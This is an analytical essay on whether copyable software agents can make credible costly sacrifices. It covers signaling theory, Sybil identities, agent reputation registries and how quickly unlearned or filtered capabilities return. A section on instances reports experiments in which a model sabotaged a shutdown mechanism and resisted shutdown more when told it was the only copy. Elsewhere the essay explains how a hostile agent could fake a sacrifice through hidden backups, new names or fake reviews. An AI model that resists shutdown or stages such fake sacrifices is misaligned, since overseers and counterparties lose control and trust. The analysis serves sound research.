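# What Counts as an Unfakeable Cost for a Copyable Software Agent

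## What makes a signal costly, and why copying changes the question

A costly signal is an action that carries information because a sender with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. When workers spend years on degrees or states move troops to a border, observers can learn something because a less able worker or a less determined state would find it harder to do the same. The economist Michael Spence formalized the idea for job markets in 1973, and political scientists later used it to study threats and promises between states.

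Software agents raise the same problem in a new form. An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that negotiate for the people they represent and check that the other side has kept its word. Two such agents may have no shared history and no court to turn to, so one might try to earn trust by making a sacrifice, such as deleting a dangerous tool or burning money. A general who burns a bridge loses it, but a program loses little or nothing if it has a backup of what it deleted, runs other copies of itself elsewhere, or can buy the thing back for a few dollars.

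### Seven days of shared data

Suppose two agents, A and B, are considering exchanging data for seven days. An honest A keeps to the deal and earns $80,000 from the exchange. A hostile A exploits B's trust and uses its access to break into B's systems. It earns $300,000 in total, and the break-in costs B $1,000,000. Whether honest or hostile, A owns an intrusion tool that cost $150,000 to develop. If B declines the exchange, A earns nothing from it.

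B, the counterpart, observes any sacrifice and decides whether to trust A. We assume that B knows all these figures but cannot see A's type, the game theory term for a sender's hidden intentions.

The easiest thing A can do is promise to behave. Economists call such a message cheap talk, since sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a company that must put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one without knowing her ability. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

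Both types of A gain if B agrees, so A is in the same position as the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general result that if the sender always wants the receiver to take one action rather than the other, no equilibrium of the game conveys any information. Suppose B initially believes that one in ten agents like A is hostile, which puts B's expected loss from a break-in at $100,000. A hostile A makes the promise as readily as an honest one, so the chance that A is hostile, given the promise, is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9). That is still one in ten, and the expected loss is still $100,000.

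Talk can credibly convey a little more when the receiver has more than two options. In an example of Wolitzky's, a seller has two goods and does not care which one the buyer takes. The buyer can then believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. In the same way, A could credibly tell B which of two datasets is more useful, but not that A itself is honest. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but B can hardly rely on that habit in a program whose honesty is in doubt.

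### The separation condition

B needs an action that an honest A would take and a hostile A would not. Separation is the situation in which this happens, so that the signal tells the types apart. It requires two things:

- The signal costs the honest type at most what being trusted is worth to it.
- The signal costs the hostile type at least what being trusted is worth to it.

For A, that means a cost of no more than $80,000 if it is honest and no less than $300,000 if it is hostile.

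Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, derive the condition for a job market in which education doesn't raise anyone's productivity but costs able workers less. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose able workers produce $60,000 and the others $40,000, while a year of education costs an able worker $5,000 and the others $10,000. Employers who pay $60,000 to anyone with two years of education then attract only able workers. A less able worker would spend $20,000 to gain $20,000, and the model assumes that workers settle such ties in favor of less education. An able worker spends $10,000 for the same gain.

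The condition is necessary, but it does not guarantee that anyone will use the signal. With these figures, once more than half of all workers are able, an employer can profitably offer everyone $50,000 without requiring a degree, and the separating arrangement no longer holds. Similarly, if hostile agents are rare enough, B does better by trusting everyone than by demanding sacrifices, although a possible loss of $1,000,000 is a strong reason to demand them.

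In the job market, the types differ in what the signal costs them, but types can also differ in how much they want to be believed. Rasmusen (2004), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, imagines a job applicant who would earn $900 if suited to the post and $100 if unsuited. A message that costs everyone $200 separates the two, because only the suited applicant finds it worth sending. A's case is the reverse. The hostile type values trust nearly four times as much as the honest type does, so no fee that costs both types the same can separate them. Rasmusen also points out that a signal need not cost the honest type anything, as long as it costs the other type too much. An intrusion tool looks promising by that standard, since an honest A has no plans to use it on B.

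### Sacrifices that inform and sacrifices that bind

Giving up the tool would also differ from burning money in that it would change what A can do next. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, built a theory of negotiation on such sacrifices. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so gives the seller little reason to believe him, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, the seller can either accept $16,000 or give up the sale.

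Promises need the same means of commitment. Schelling remarks that a company's "right" to be sued looks like a burden but lets the company borrow, because a lender can hold it to its word. His closest parallel to A's tool is an island that two countries agree not to use for military purposes. They may have to destroy the island's usefulness to make the agreement hold. He also saw that a bond can be undone, since the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A forfeit only transfers money, and whoever stands to receive it can waive it.

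Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, modeled two ways a leader might back up a threat. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, and the money is gone whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands by taking a public position that would bring punishment at home if the leader backed down. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

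A pure sunk cost gives the observer evidence of the sender's intentions without changing the sender's later options. Tying hands removes one of those options or attaches a penalty to it. Many real sacrifices do some of both, and Fearon thought pure sunk costs were rare. Troops at the border, for example, are expensive, but they also make the war easier to win.

A hostile A that has burned money can still break in, so the burning protects B only if it keeps hostile agents from making the offer at all. If A instead destroys its only means of breaking in, B is safe from a break-in even if A is hostile, and B no longer has to guess A's intentions. B's safety then depends on whether the destroyed tool was A's only one, whether any copy exists, and whether A can build or buy another within the week.

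Senders who bind themselves give up the freedom to choose later, and this loss can look small in the models. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues from Cold War crises that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. If that is right, senders have good reason to look bound while staying free, which a software agent can do by keeping a hidden backup.

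### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) found that Fearon's two types left gaps. He sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the final amount depends on what the sender does afterward. This gives four kinds of cost, and the table adds a software example of each.

| | Same amount whatever the sender does later | Amount depends on what the sender does later |
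|---|---|---|
| Paid now | **Sunk cost.** An agent sends money to an address from which nobody can ever spend it. | **Reducible cost.** An agent pays to build a converter for its partner's data and earns the price back only by completing the exchange. |
| Paid later | **Installment cost.** An agent takes on a year of daily payments to an outside monitor. | **Tied-hands cost.** An agent signs its promise with the key by which all its customers know it, and loses their business if it breaks the promise. |

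The costs in the right-hand column are contingent, meaning that their final size depends on later conduct. The simplest example is a deposit that A forfeits on betrayal. Software already has tools for arranging such costs. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues describe cryptographic commitment devices, already in use, that coordinate algorithmic agents with real money at stake.

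One action can combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, in Quek's example, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep is weaker evidence than the construction if the sender can stop paying for it. Quek observes that such an installment signal may need a tied-hands arrangement to be credible. This caution applies especially to a program that can shut down one day and restart under another name the next.

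A sender who incurs a reducible cost does part of what its announced action requires in advance, whether that action is good conduct or something else. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is easier to believe if their bags are already packed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation was troublesome and expensive, but it made a war less costly to fight if one came. Quek also ran survey experiments on how far each kind of cost persuades people, and these bear on how large a sacrifice has to be.

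CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has applied the four headings to AI policy. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands) and large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs). The senders are governments and companies, and a company cannot recover money it spent on a laboratory by restoring a backup.

### What a software agent can give up

An agent has several things that it could offer to lose. They differ in whether a copy is as good as the original.

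| Part | What it is | Can the agent keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Running copies of the agent | Yes, given the weights and a computer to run them on |
| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Yes, if it can reach the file; whoever has the file can run the model |
| Memory | Notes, logs and records from earlier work | Yes |
| Tools | Programs the agent can use | Yes if it holds the code; no if the tool is a service on someone else's machines |
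| Credentials | Passwords and keys that open accounts | The key, yes; the access ends when the issuer revokes it |
| Money | A balance at a bank or on a digital ledger | No; a second copy of the key does not double the balance |
| Compute | Processor time and the electricity for it | No; an hour spent is gone |

Weights, memory and the code of a tool are information, so deleting one copy leaves the others intact, and making another takes very few resources. An instance is nearly as easy to replace, since anyone with its weights and memory can start it again. Money and compute are scarce in the ordinary sense. Credentials fall in between, because the string of characters is information, but someone else decides whether it gives access.

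Now suppose A offers to delete its intrusion tool, apparently giving up something worth $150,000. A hostile A first puts a copy on another machine, so the deletion costs it nothing and it can still collect its $300,000. An honest A that erases every copy loses whatever the tool was worth to it. If it sells security tests and still values the tool at the full $150,000, it would lose more than the $80,000 that the exchange brings in, so it would keep the tool and forgo the deal. Only hostile agents would then make the offer, so the offer would still separate the types, but it would mark an agent as hostile instead of honest.

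A hostile A that has a copy can still do everything it could do before, so the binding effect fails along with the signal. The standard example of binding is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and one visibly throws out the steering wheel. Leskelä applies this example to AI systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Leskelä notes that even if an agent opened its internal structure to inspection, it would take a counterpart a lot of effort to make sure that the agent had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand, as a driver might by hiding a second steering wheel under the seat.

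We therefore learn little from inspecting the instance that made the offer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes certification, which covers claims about an agent or a single instance of it, from identity binding, which links an agent to a real person or company. A certificate that this instance of A lacks the intrusion tool doesn't show whether other instances have it. Knowing which company runs A helps more, because that company is the most likely to have a backup.

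### Four questions about any sacrifice

Someone judging an offer like A's, or choosing one to make, can start by asking who loses. If one instance of A deletes its tool while the company behind it runs fifty others that still have theirs, the party that would profit from the break-in has lost nothing.

The next question is whether A can undo the loss. That depends on the restoration cost, which is the least money and time A needs to regain what it gave up, by any route. The tool's $150,000 development cost is a poor guide to this, since copying a file back takes seconds. The time matters only relative to the exposure period, during which B can be harmed if its trust is misplaced. Here that period is seven days, so if A could not get the tool back for a month, the loss would be effectively permanent.

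B must also be able to check that A has erased every copy. If A has done so but can't show it, being honest doesn't help A.

Finally, a sacrifice that is real, lasting and visible can still be too small for what is at stake. Burning $1,000 might settle a dispute over a $500 purchase, but a hostile A that could gain $300,000 would readily pay it.

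## Who bears the loss when an agent can run many copies

A sacrifice can deter a hostile agent only if the loss falls on whoever would gain from betrayal. With people, the person who loses is usually the one who would gain. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine twins, Anna and Betty, for whom this fails because Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't restrain Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongdoing and hand over her savings before a court can seize them. The penalty has to fall on Betty in the first case and on both twins in the second.

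The same goes for a voluntary sacrifice. Suppose A runs as 50 instances with the same weights, tools and goals. B has to work out whether the $300,000 from a break-in would benefit a single instance, all the instances that share a goal, or the company that owns them. A's account with its customers is a fourth candidate. The account has no interests of its own, but whoever holds it loses the business it brings in.

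| What happens | Loss to the instance | Loss to the 50 as a group | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance shuts down for good | Its whole future, if it values that | The cost of starting another | The same |
| A closes the account its customers know | None, if it can work under another | The business that came through the account | The same, minus what moves to the owner's other accounts |
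| The owner pays a $50,000 penalty | None | Whatever the owner then cuts from A's budget | $50,000 |

B can sue the owner, which has a bank account, so making the owner bear the loss works if the owner ordered the break-in or could have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues argue that often neither will be true. An agent's goals come from its training, its instructions and its surroundings, and no human knows them exactly. An owner who checked every step would lose the benefit of having an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only the owner liable to a legal system in which Wal-Mart, but never the employee, answers for a murder the employee commits.

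If A is hostile because its owner is, B should look for a loss to the owner. If A is hostile independently of its owner, the loss has to reduce the resources A needs for its own goals. B often won't know which is the case, and then it needs a sacrifice that hurts both A and its owner.

### Ending one of fifty instances

Ending an instance costs its group only what the surviving copies cannot replace. We can write this as a sum:

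loss to the group = cost of a restart + earnings missed in the meantime + value of anything only that instance had

Suppose a restart costs A 5 cents and takes two minutes, and each instance earns $72 a day. If A shuts one down while B watches and then starts another, it pays 5 cents and loses 10 cents of earnings, for a total of 15 cents. For B to tell a hostile A from one that isn't, the shutdown would have to cost a hostile A at least $300,000.

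Ending more instances hardly helps. A needs only one for the break-in, and restarting the other 49 would cost $7.35 at the same rate. If A actually left 49 switched off for all seven days, it would lose $24,696 in earnings, but an honest A would lose the same amount, and a hostile A would still gain far more than it lost. Even ending all 50 achieves little if A has a stored backup.

The last term in the sum allows for exceptions. One instance may have worked with a client for a year and taken notes that no other instance has. If those notes are worth $20,000 to A, destroying them along with the instance costs A $20,000. But A could avoid this loss by letting the other 49 instances read the notes beforehand, and has good reason to do so.

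An instance might also value its own continuation. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. An instance with such a goal would lose its chance to achieve it if it shut down, however many copies survived.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. If so, ending one instance of 50 is an even weaker sacrifice, because the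 survivors partly make up for the loss. But the prompt's effect was fairly small, and a change in behavior after a change of prompt is weak evidence of what a model would give up to keep running.

An instance that shuts down before the exchange can't benefit from B's trust afterward. If it volunteers, it presumably cares more about the survivors' success than about its own continuation, so B shouldn't count its end as a heavy loss. If another instance or the owner chose it, the loss falls on a party that didn't make the decision, as it did on Anna. The threat of shutdown after a betrayal could restrain an instance that wants to continue, but only if it expects to be the one shut down.

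### Staking a name

A could instead offer as collateral the name that attracts its customers. This is a tied-hands cost, because A loses business only if it is hostile and B reports the break-in. How much it loses depends on how quickly it can replace the name.

Suppose A's established name brings in $25,000 a month more than a new one would, and that a new name closes the gap at a steady rate. If catching up takes six months, losing the old name costs A $75,000. The loss reaches $300,000 only if catching up takes two years. If A already has a second name with an equally good record, A may lose nothing.

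B therefore needs to know how many names A has, but this is hard to find out over a network. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes entities, the actual parties on a network, from the identities they present. In a Sybil attack, one entity poses as many by presenting multiple identities. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network meets.

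Giving each identity a puzzle that takes computing power to solve is not a reliable way to count the entities behind the identities, because an entity with 50 times the minimum resources can pass as 50 participants. If the tests come one after another, it can reuse the same machine each time and pass as any number. Storage is harder to reuse, because the tester can keep asking for samples of the data it sent, but the test then takes up most of the space that participants need for their work. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help either, because an attacker that controls enough identities to supply the required vouchers can admit as many more as it likes.

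Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how the ability to change names freely affects cooperation. Players are paired at random in each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. When names are permanent, others can punish a cheat in the next round, so everyone does best to cooperate. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can keep the extra 1 and avoid punishment by returning under a new name.

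If the players agreed that everyone would stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, cheating would be unattractive even when new names are free. But one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would then end cooperation for everybody.

A sturdier arrangement requires newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again, but the burden falls mostly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than this arrangement. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, it wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would yield.

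An entry fee could replace the dues, but there may be no fee that deters rich cheaters without also keeping poor players out. In one example, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so the fee must be more than 100 to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering. The poor would not pay that much, because a lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 units to a player.

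If A arrives with a new name, it has nothing to stake, however honest it is, and should expect worse terms than an established agent. In the model, having newcomers hand something over to veterans is more efficient than having both sides start with small transactions. B still has a reason to prefer starting small, because a hostile A would willingly give a discount to get access to $300,000.

### What an agent's record is worth today

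An old name is better collateral, provided its record is genuine. ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets clients post public reviews of agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to May 2026, and found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of coordinated Sybil behavior. Without those reviewers' feedback, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% of those on Base would have no reviews left.

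The median cost of posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. A could post a thousand good reviews of itself on Ethereum for about $55. The rules forbid an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but A can post from new addresses. Each identity is also a transferable token, so A could buy one that already has a good record, or sell its own before anyone hears of the break-in.

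Payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing payments outward from parties the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, which made it about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that looks for similar buyers. If the same proportion held for B, and B had spent $50,000 in such a market, A could fake a good rating for roughly $10,000. The payments in the data were also tiny, averaging about 9 cents (66 million payments worth $6.1 million), and an agent that has been honest with such small sums may not be honest with $300,000.

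*AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer puts at risk. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains how a good score might even make matters worse. In its model, a better reputation attracts more business. The agent can earn a fee on that business, or it can steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name. If the fee is 2% and the agent can steal half, then with $10,000 of business it chooses between a $200 fee and a $5,000 theft. With $1,000,000, it chooses between $20,000 and $500,000. The future income it would forfeit by stealing also grows, but if it can rebuild its reputation quickly, stealing is likely to be more profitable.

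### Tying the copies to one party

Several proposals would make names harder to abandon by linking each one to a party that persists. Friedman and Resnick suggested that an intermediary issue each person only one identifier for a given setting, such as an auction site. The intermediary can use a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify the identifier without learning which person uses it. Players could still take other names, but nobody would trust those names. The intermediary has to check who the applicants are, and someone could borrow other people's identities to get extra identifiers. For A, the applicant would have to be its owner, because a program can produce any number of applicants.

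*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes agent IDs, which identify an instance and can carry its certificates and a link to its owner. The link works somewhat like a license plate registration, which need not be public as long as the right people can look it up after an accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such links would weaken a Sybil attack. If a hundred endorsements trace to one verified owner, a reputation system can disregard them. B could also see that A's 50 instances share an owner, and could pursue that owner if one of them broke in.

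These identifiers have weaknesses. Many online accounts lead only to a pseudonym. Someone can strip identifying data from a message, and users have legitimate reasons to want privacy. An ID is useful only if other parties recognize it, so the system needs wide adoption. Even a secure ID can carry a reputation that no longer fits the agent, because the owner can retrain or redirect the agent after it earns that reputation. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classical reputation systems do not directly address this problem.

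An ID that traces an agent to its owner also does little if the agent has its own goals. For that case, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would act only through cryptographic keys, and a public registry would list its owners. An AI with the main key could give other instances narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.

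Arbel and colleagues expect an AI with the main key to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, since an AI with different goals could spend the A-corp's money on its own projects. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money, so over time each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent. If that is right, B wouldn't need to know how many instances A runs. Ending one instance would barely affect the A-corp, but losing its assets or its name would hurt the whole group.

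That prediction about how A-corps would develop is untested, and the registry does not exist yet. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, because some agents will lie about who they are and some counterparties will prefer not to know. They want the law to require A-corps eventually. They also consider the worry that an AI would behave well only until its company was rich enough to profit from betrayal. They answer that courts could confiscate the company's assets and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it. They would rely on taxes and elected governments to address the worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy.

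A more immediate worry for B is that the same AIs could run several A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new company costs money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But unlike AT&T, a hostile A plans to ruin its company's reputation, and it needs only one spare company to carry on afterwards.

An A-corp can also have too little money to lose. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed. Still, if A's company has $10,000, B can't count on recovering more than that, and the prospect of losing it won't deter a $300,000 theft. Checking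 the balance at the start isn't enough either, because the owner may be free to pay the money out as dividends and wind up the company. If the account holds $400,000 on the first day of the exchange, that protects B only if the money is still there on the seventh.

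## What it costs to restore a deleted tool or a removed capability

Even when a loss falls on the party that would profit from betrayal, that party may be able to undo it. When A deletes its intrusion tool, it loses the use of the tool until it has a replacement, and it has to pay for the replacement, which may cost far less than the original $150,000. If a replacement would cost more than the tool is worth, A does without. This puts a ceiling on the loss:

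loss = the smaller of (a) what the tool is worth to A and (b) the price of restoring it + earnings missed in the meantime

If A has several ways to restore the tool, (b) is the lowest of their totals. A counterpart that overlooks an easy way to restore it will therefore overestimate A's sacrifice.

### Ways to get a capability back

| Route | What A does | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Copies the file back from another machine | No other copy exists |
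| Reinstallation | Downloads or buys the program again | Nobody offers it |
| Rebuilding | Writes the program again from notes or memory | A has lost the notes and the know-how |
| Retraining | Trains a model until it regains the skill | A lacks the weights, the data or the computing power |
| Copying from another model | Trains its own model on the answers of one that has the skill | The other model's provider cuts A off |
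| Renting | Pays to use someone else's tool or model | No provider will serve A |

Renting is easy to miss because A never owns the rented tool. If a provider rents out a comparable intrusion tool for $500 a day, A can delete its own tool in the morning and use the rented one to break in that afternoon.

Engineers use the term distillation for copying from another model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to train its own Kimi K3. The Decoder also reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a developer that gives up a leading skill could download a model with a similar one within a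 year. That delay is long enough to protect a seven-day exchange but too short to protect a ten-year treaty.

### When a cheap loss still protects the counterpart

Suppose A's tool earns $200 a day in legitimate security tests, and A can rebuild it from notes in 21 days for $5,000. Deleting the tool costs A nothing if it has a backup. Otherwise, A loses $9,200, which is the $5,000 rebuild plus $4,200 in missed income.

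An honest A that can rebuild the tool for so little would give it up for an $80,000 deal. A hostile A with no backup would do the same, because although it could no longer break in, it could keep to the deal and earn the same $80,000. B therefore can't infer anything about A's intentions from the deletion.

B is still safe, because A needs 21 days to restore the tool and the exposure period lasts only seven, so A can't use it to break in during the exchange. A's $9,200 sacrifice protects B from a $1,000,000 loss. Burning $150,000 would work much worse, because only a hostile A could still profit from the deal after burning that much.

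B should therefore consider how long restoration takes as well as its price. If restoration takes longer than the exposure period, the sacrifice binds A even if the price of restoration is low. If restoration is quicker, the price must be high enough to make betrayal unprofitable.

A could also pay to restore the tool faster. Suppose $60,000 of outside help would let A rebuild it in five days. An honest A has no reason to hurry. A hostile A would have two days left for the break-in, which would earn it $300,000, or $240,000 after paying for the help. Honest dealing would earn it only $80,000, so it would pay up to about $220,000 for speed. B should therefore estimate how fast A could restore the tool for $220,000, rather than how long the cheapest method would take.

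A can also start rebuilding before it deletes the original. If it starts 15 days early, the new tool is ready on day six of the exchange. The exposure period may also outlast the exchange. If A collects passwords during the seven days and B never changes them, A can return on day 22 with its rebuilt tool. The seven-day figure is right only if B cuts off A's access when the exchange ends.

B might ask A to destroy its notes as well, which would make rebuilding slower and more expensive. But an honest A would also bear the added expense, and it will refuse if it would lose more than $80,000. A sacrifice that is slow but not expensive to undo suits both of them.

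### Skills that sit in a model's weights

A language model can learn to find and exploit flaws in software, so A's ability to break in might be part of the model rather than a separate program that someone could delete. The model's developer can suppress the skill after training, which researchers call unlearning, or filter the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill.

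To measure how long either kind of removal lasts, researchers fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of texts, and count how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on before the missing ability returns.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version sent flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check and used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

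They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the models were still resistant to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. So the experiment shows that regaining the knowledge costs more than $100 in a small model, a lower bound far below $300,000.

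Putting the missing information in the prompt is quicker than retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about the missing biology well. An agent with a search engine may therefore need only seconds to make up for what its model never learned. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

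Later experiments compared the two approaches more directly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how quickly models recovered forgotten knowledge when half of the new training text was about the missing subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine. It filtered the data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

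| Study | Fine-tuning that restored a skill suppressed after training | Fine-tuning that restored a skill filtered out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 13 million tokens | 92 million tokens with a strict filter, 85 million with a weak one |
| Rathi and Radford, largest model | Their baseline | 1.5 times the baseline after removing documents, 13 times after removing tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, largest model | 0.15 million tokens, in a model with filtered data as well | 0.10 million after removing documents, 0.23 million after removing tokens, 2.09 million with suppression during training |

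Token counts differ enormously between studies, partly because the studies use different models and different tests of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when a model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues test recovery with factual questions about biology. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they favor acting before or during training rather than after. The suppressed model in *DETER* resisted recovery slightly longer than the model with document filtering alone, but it combined both methods.

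Rathi and Radford also found that, after token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors measure how much medical knowledge the model lacks, not how hard that knowledge is to restore. Fine-tuning on medical papers closes the gap with far less computing power than the original training took.

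In *DETER*'s best result, suppressing a capability during training raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore it about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. That is still only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels, and 0.01% of the model's original training data. The advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject it was supposed to retain. An honest agent that gives up hacking in this way might similarly lose some skill at defending software.

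Suppressed skills can return without anyone trying to restore them. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget harmful material. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 general-purpose examples, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40% of the time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on unrelated, harmless data. So an honest A that suppressed its hacking skill could later regain it by accident in a routine update. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't regain their missing biology when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text.

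Filtering training data is harder to undo, but an existing agent like A can't offer it because it has already been trained. Its developer would have to train a new model on filtered data and replace A with it, and the old weights would still exist unless the developer destroyed them. All of these experiments measure how much work it would take someone with only the weakened model to recover the capability, but a developer who has the original can just load it.

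### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Such a removal can be small, as a recent commercial release shows. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed cyber-related data and training exercises but kept general coding. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

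Moonshot also measured how much the removal lowered the model's performance. In the company's test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model gets three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

This would do little to reassure a rival. If the scores were the chances that A's break-in succeeds, a hostile A's expected gain would fall only from $271,500 to $243,000, and the expected damage to B from $905,000 to $810,000, so A would still have a strong incentive to try.

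The lost skill is also easy to replace. Moonshot trained the stronger version to make the comparison, and a rival would have to assume that the company still has it. Even without it, Moonshot could use a competitor's model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, which would recover about half of the lost 9.5 points.

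The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found may not apply here either. They filtered the data from the beginning, while Moonshot removed material from later stages of training. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Maier notes that the model learned to hack through broad training on code, without anyone setting out to teach it.

Moonshot was trying to limit misuse by people who download the model, not to reassure a rival, and a small reduction may be worth having for that purpose. The company was also right to compare the model with a version trained without the removal, because only that comparison shows what Moonshot gave up. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown hacking ability more than doubling.

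### Disarmament games

Game theorists have formally explained why a player might want fewer options. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses Deng and Conitzer's earlier idea of disarmament, in which a player commits not to use some of its actions. If the other players believe the commitment, everyone plays the game without those actions.

A's situation makes a simple example. Assume B knows that A is hostile.

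| | B agrees to the exchange | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the deal | A earns $80,000 and B benefits | A earns nothing |
| A breaks in | A earns $300,000 and B loses $1,000,000 | A earns nothing |

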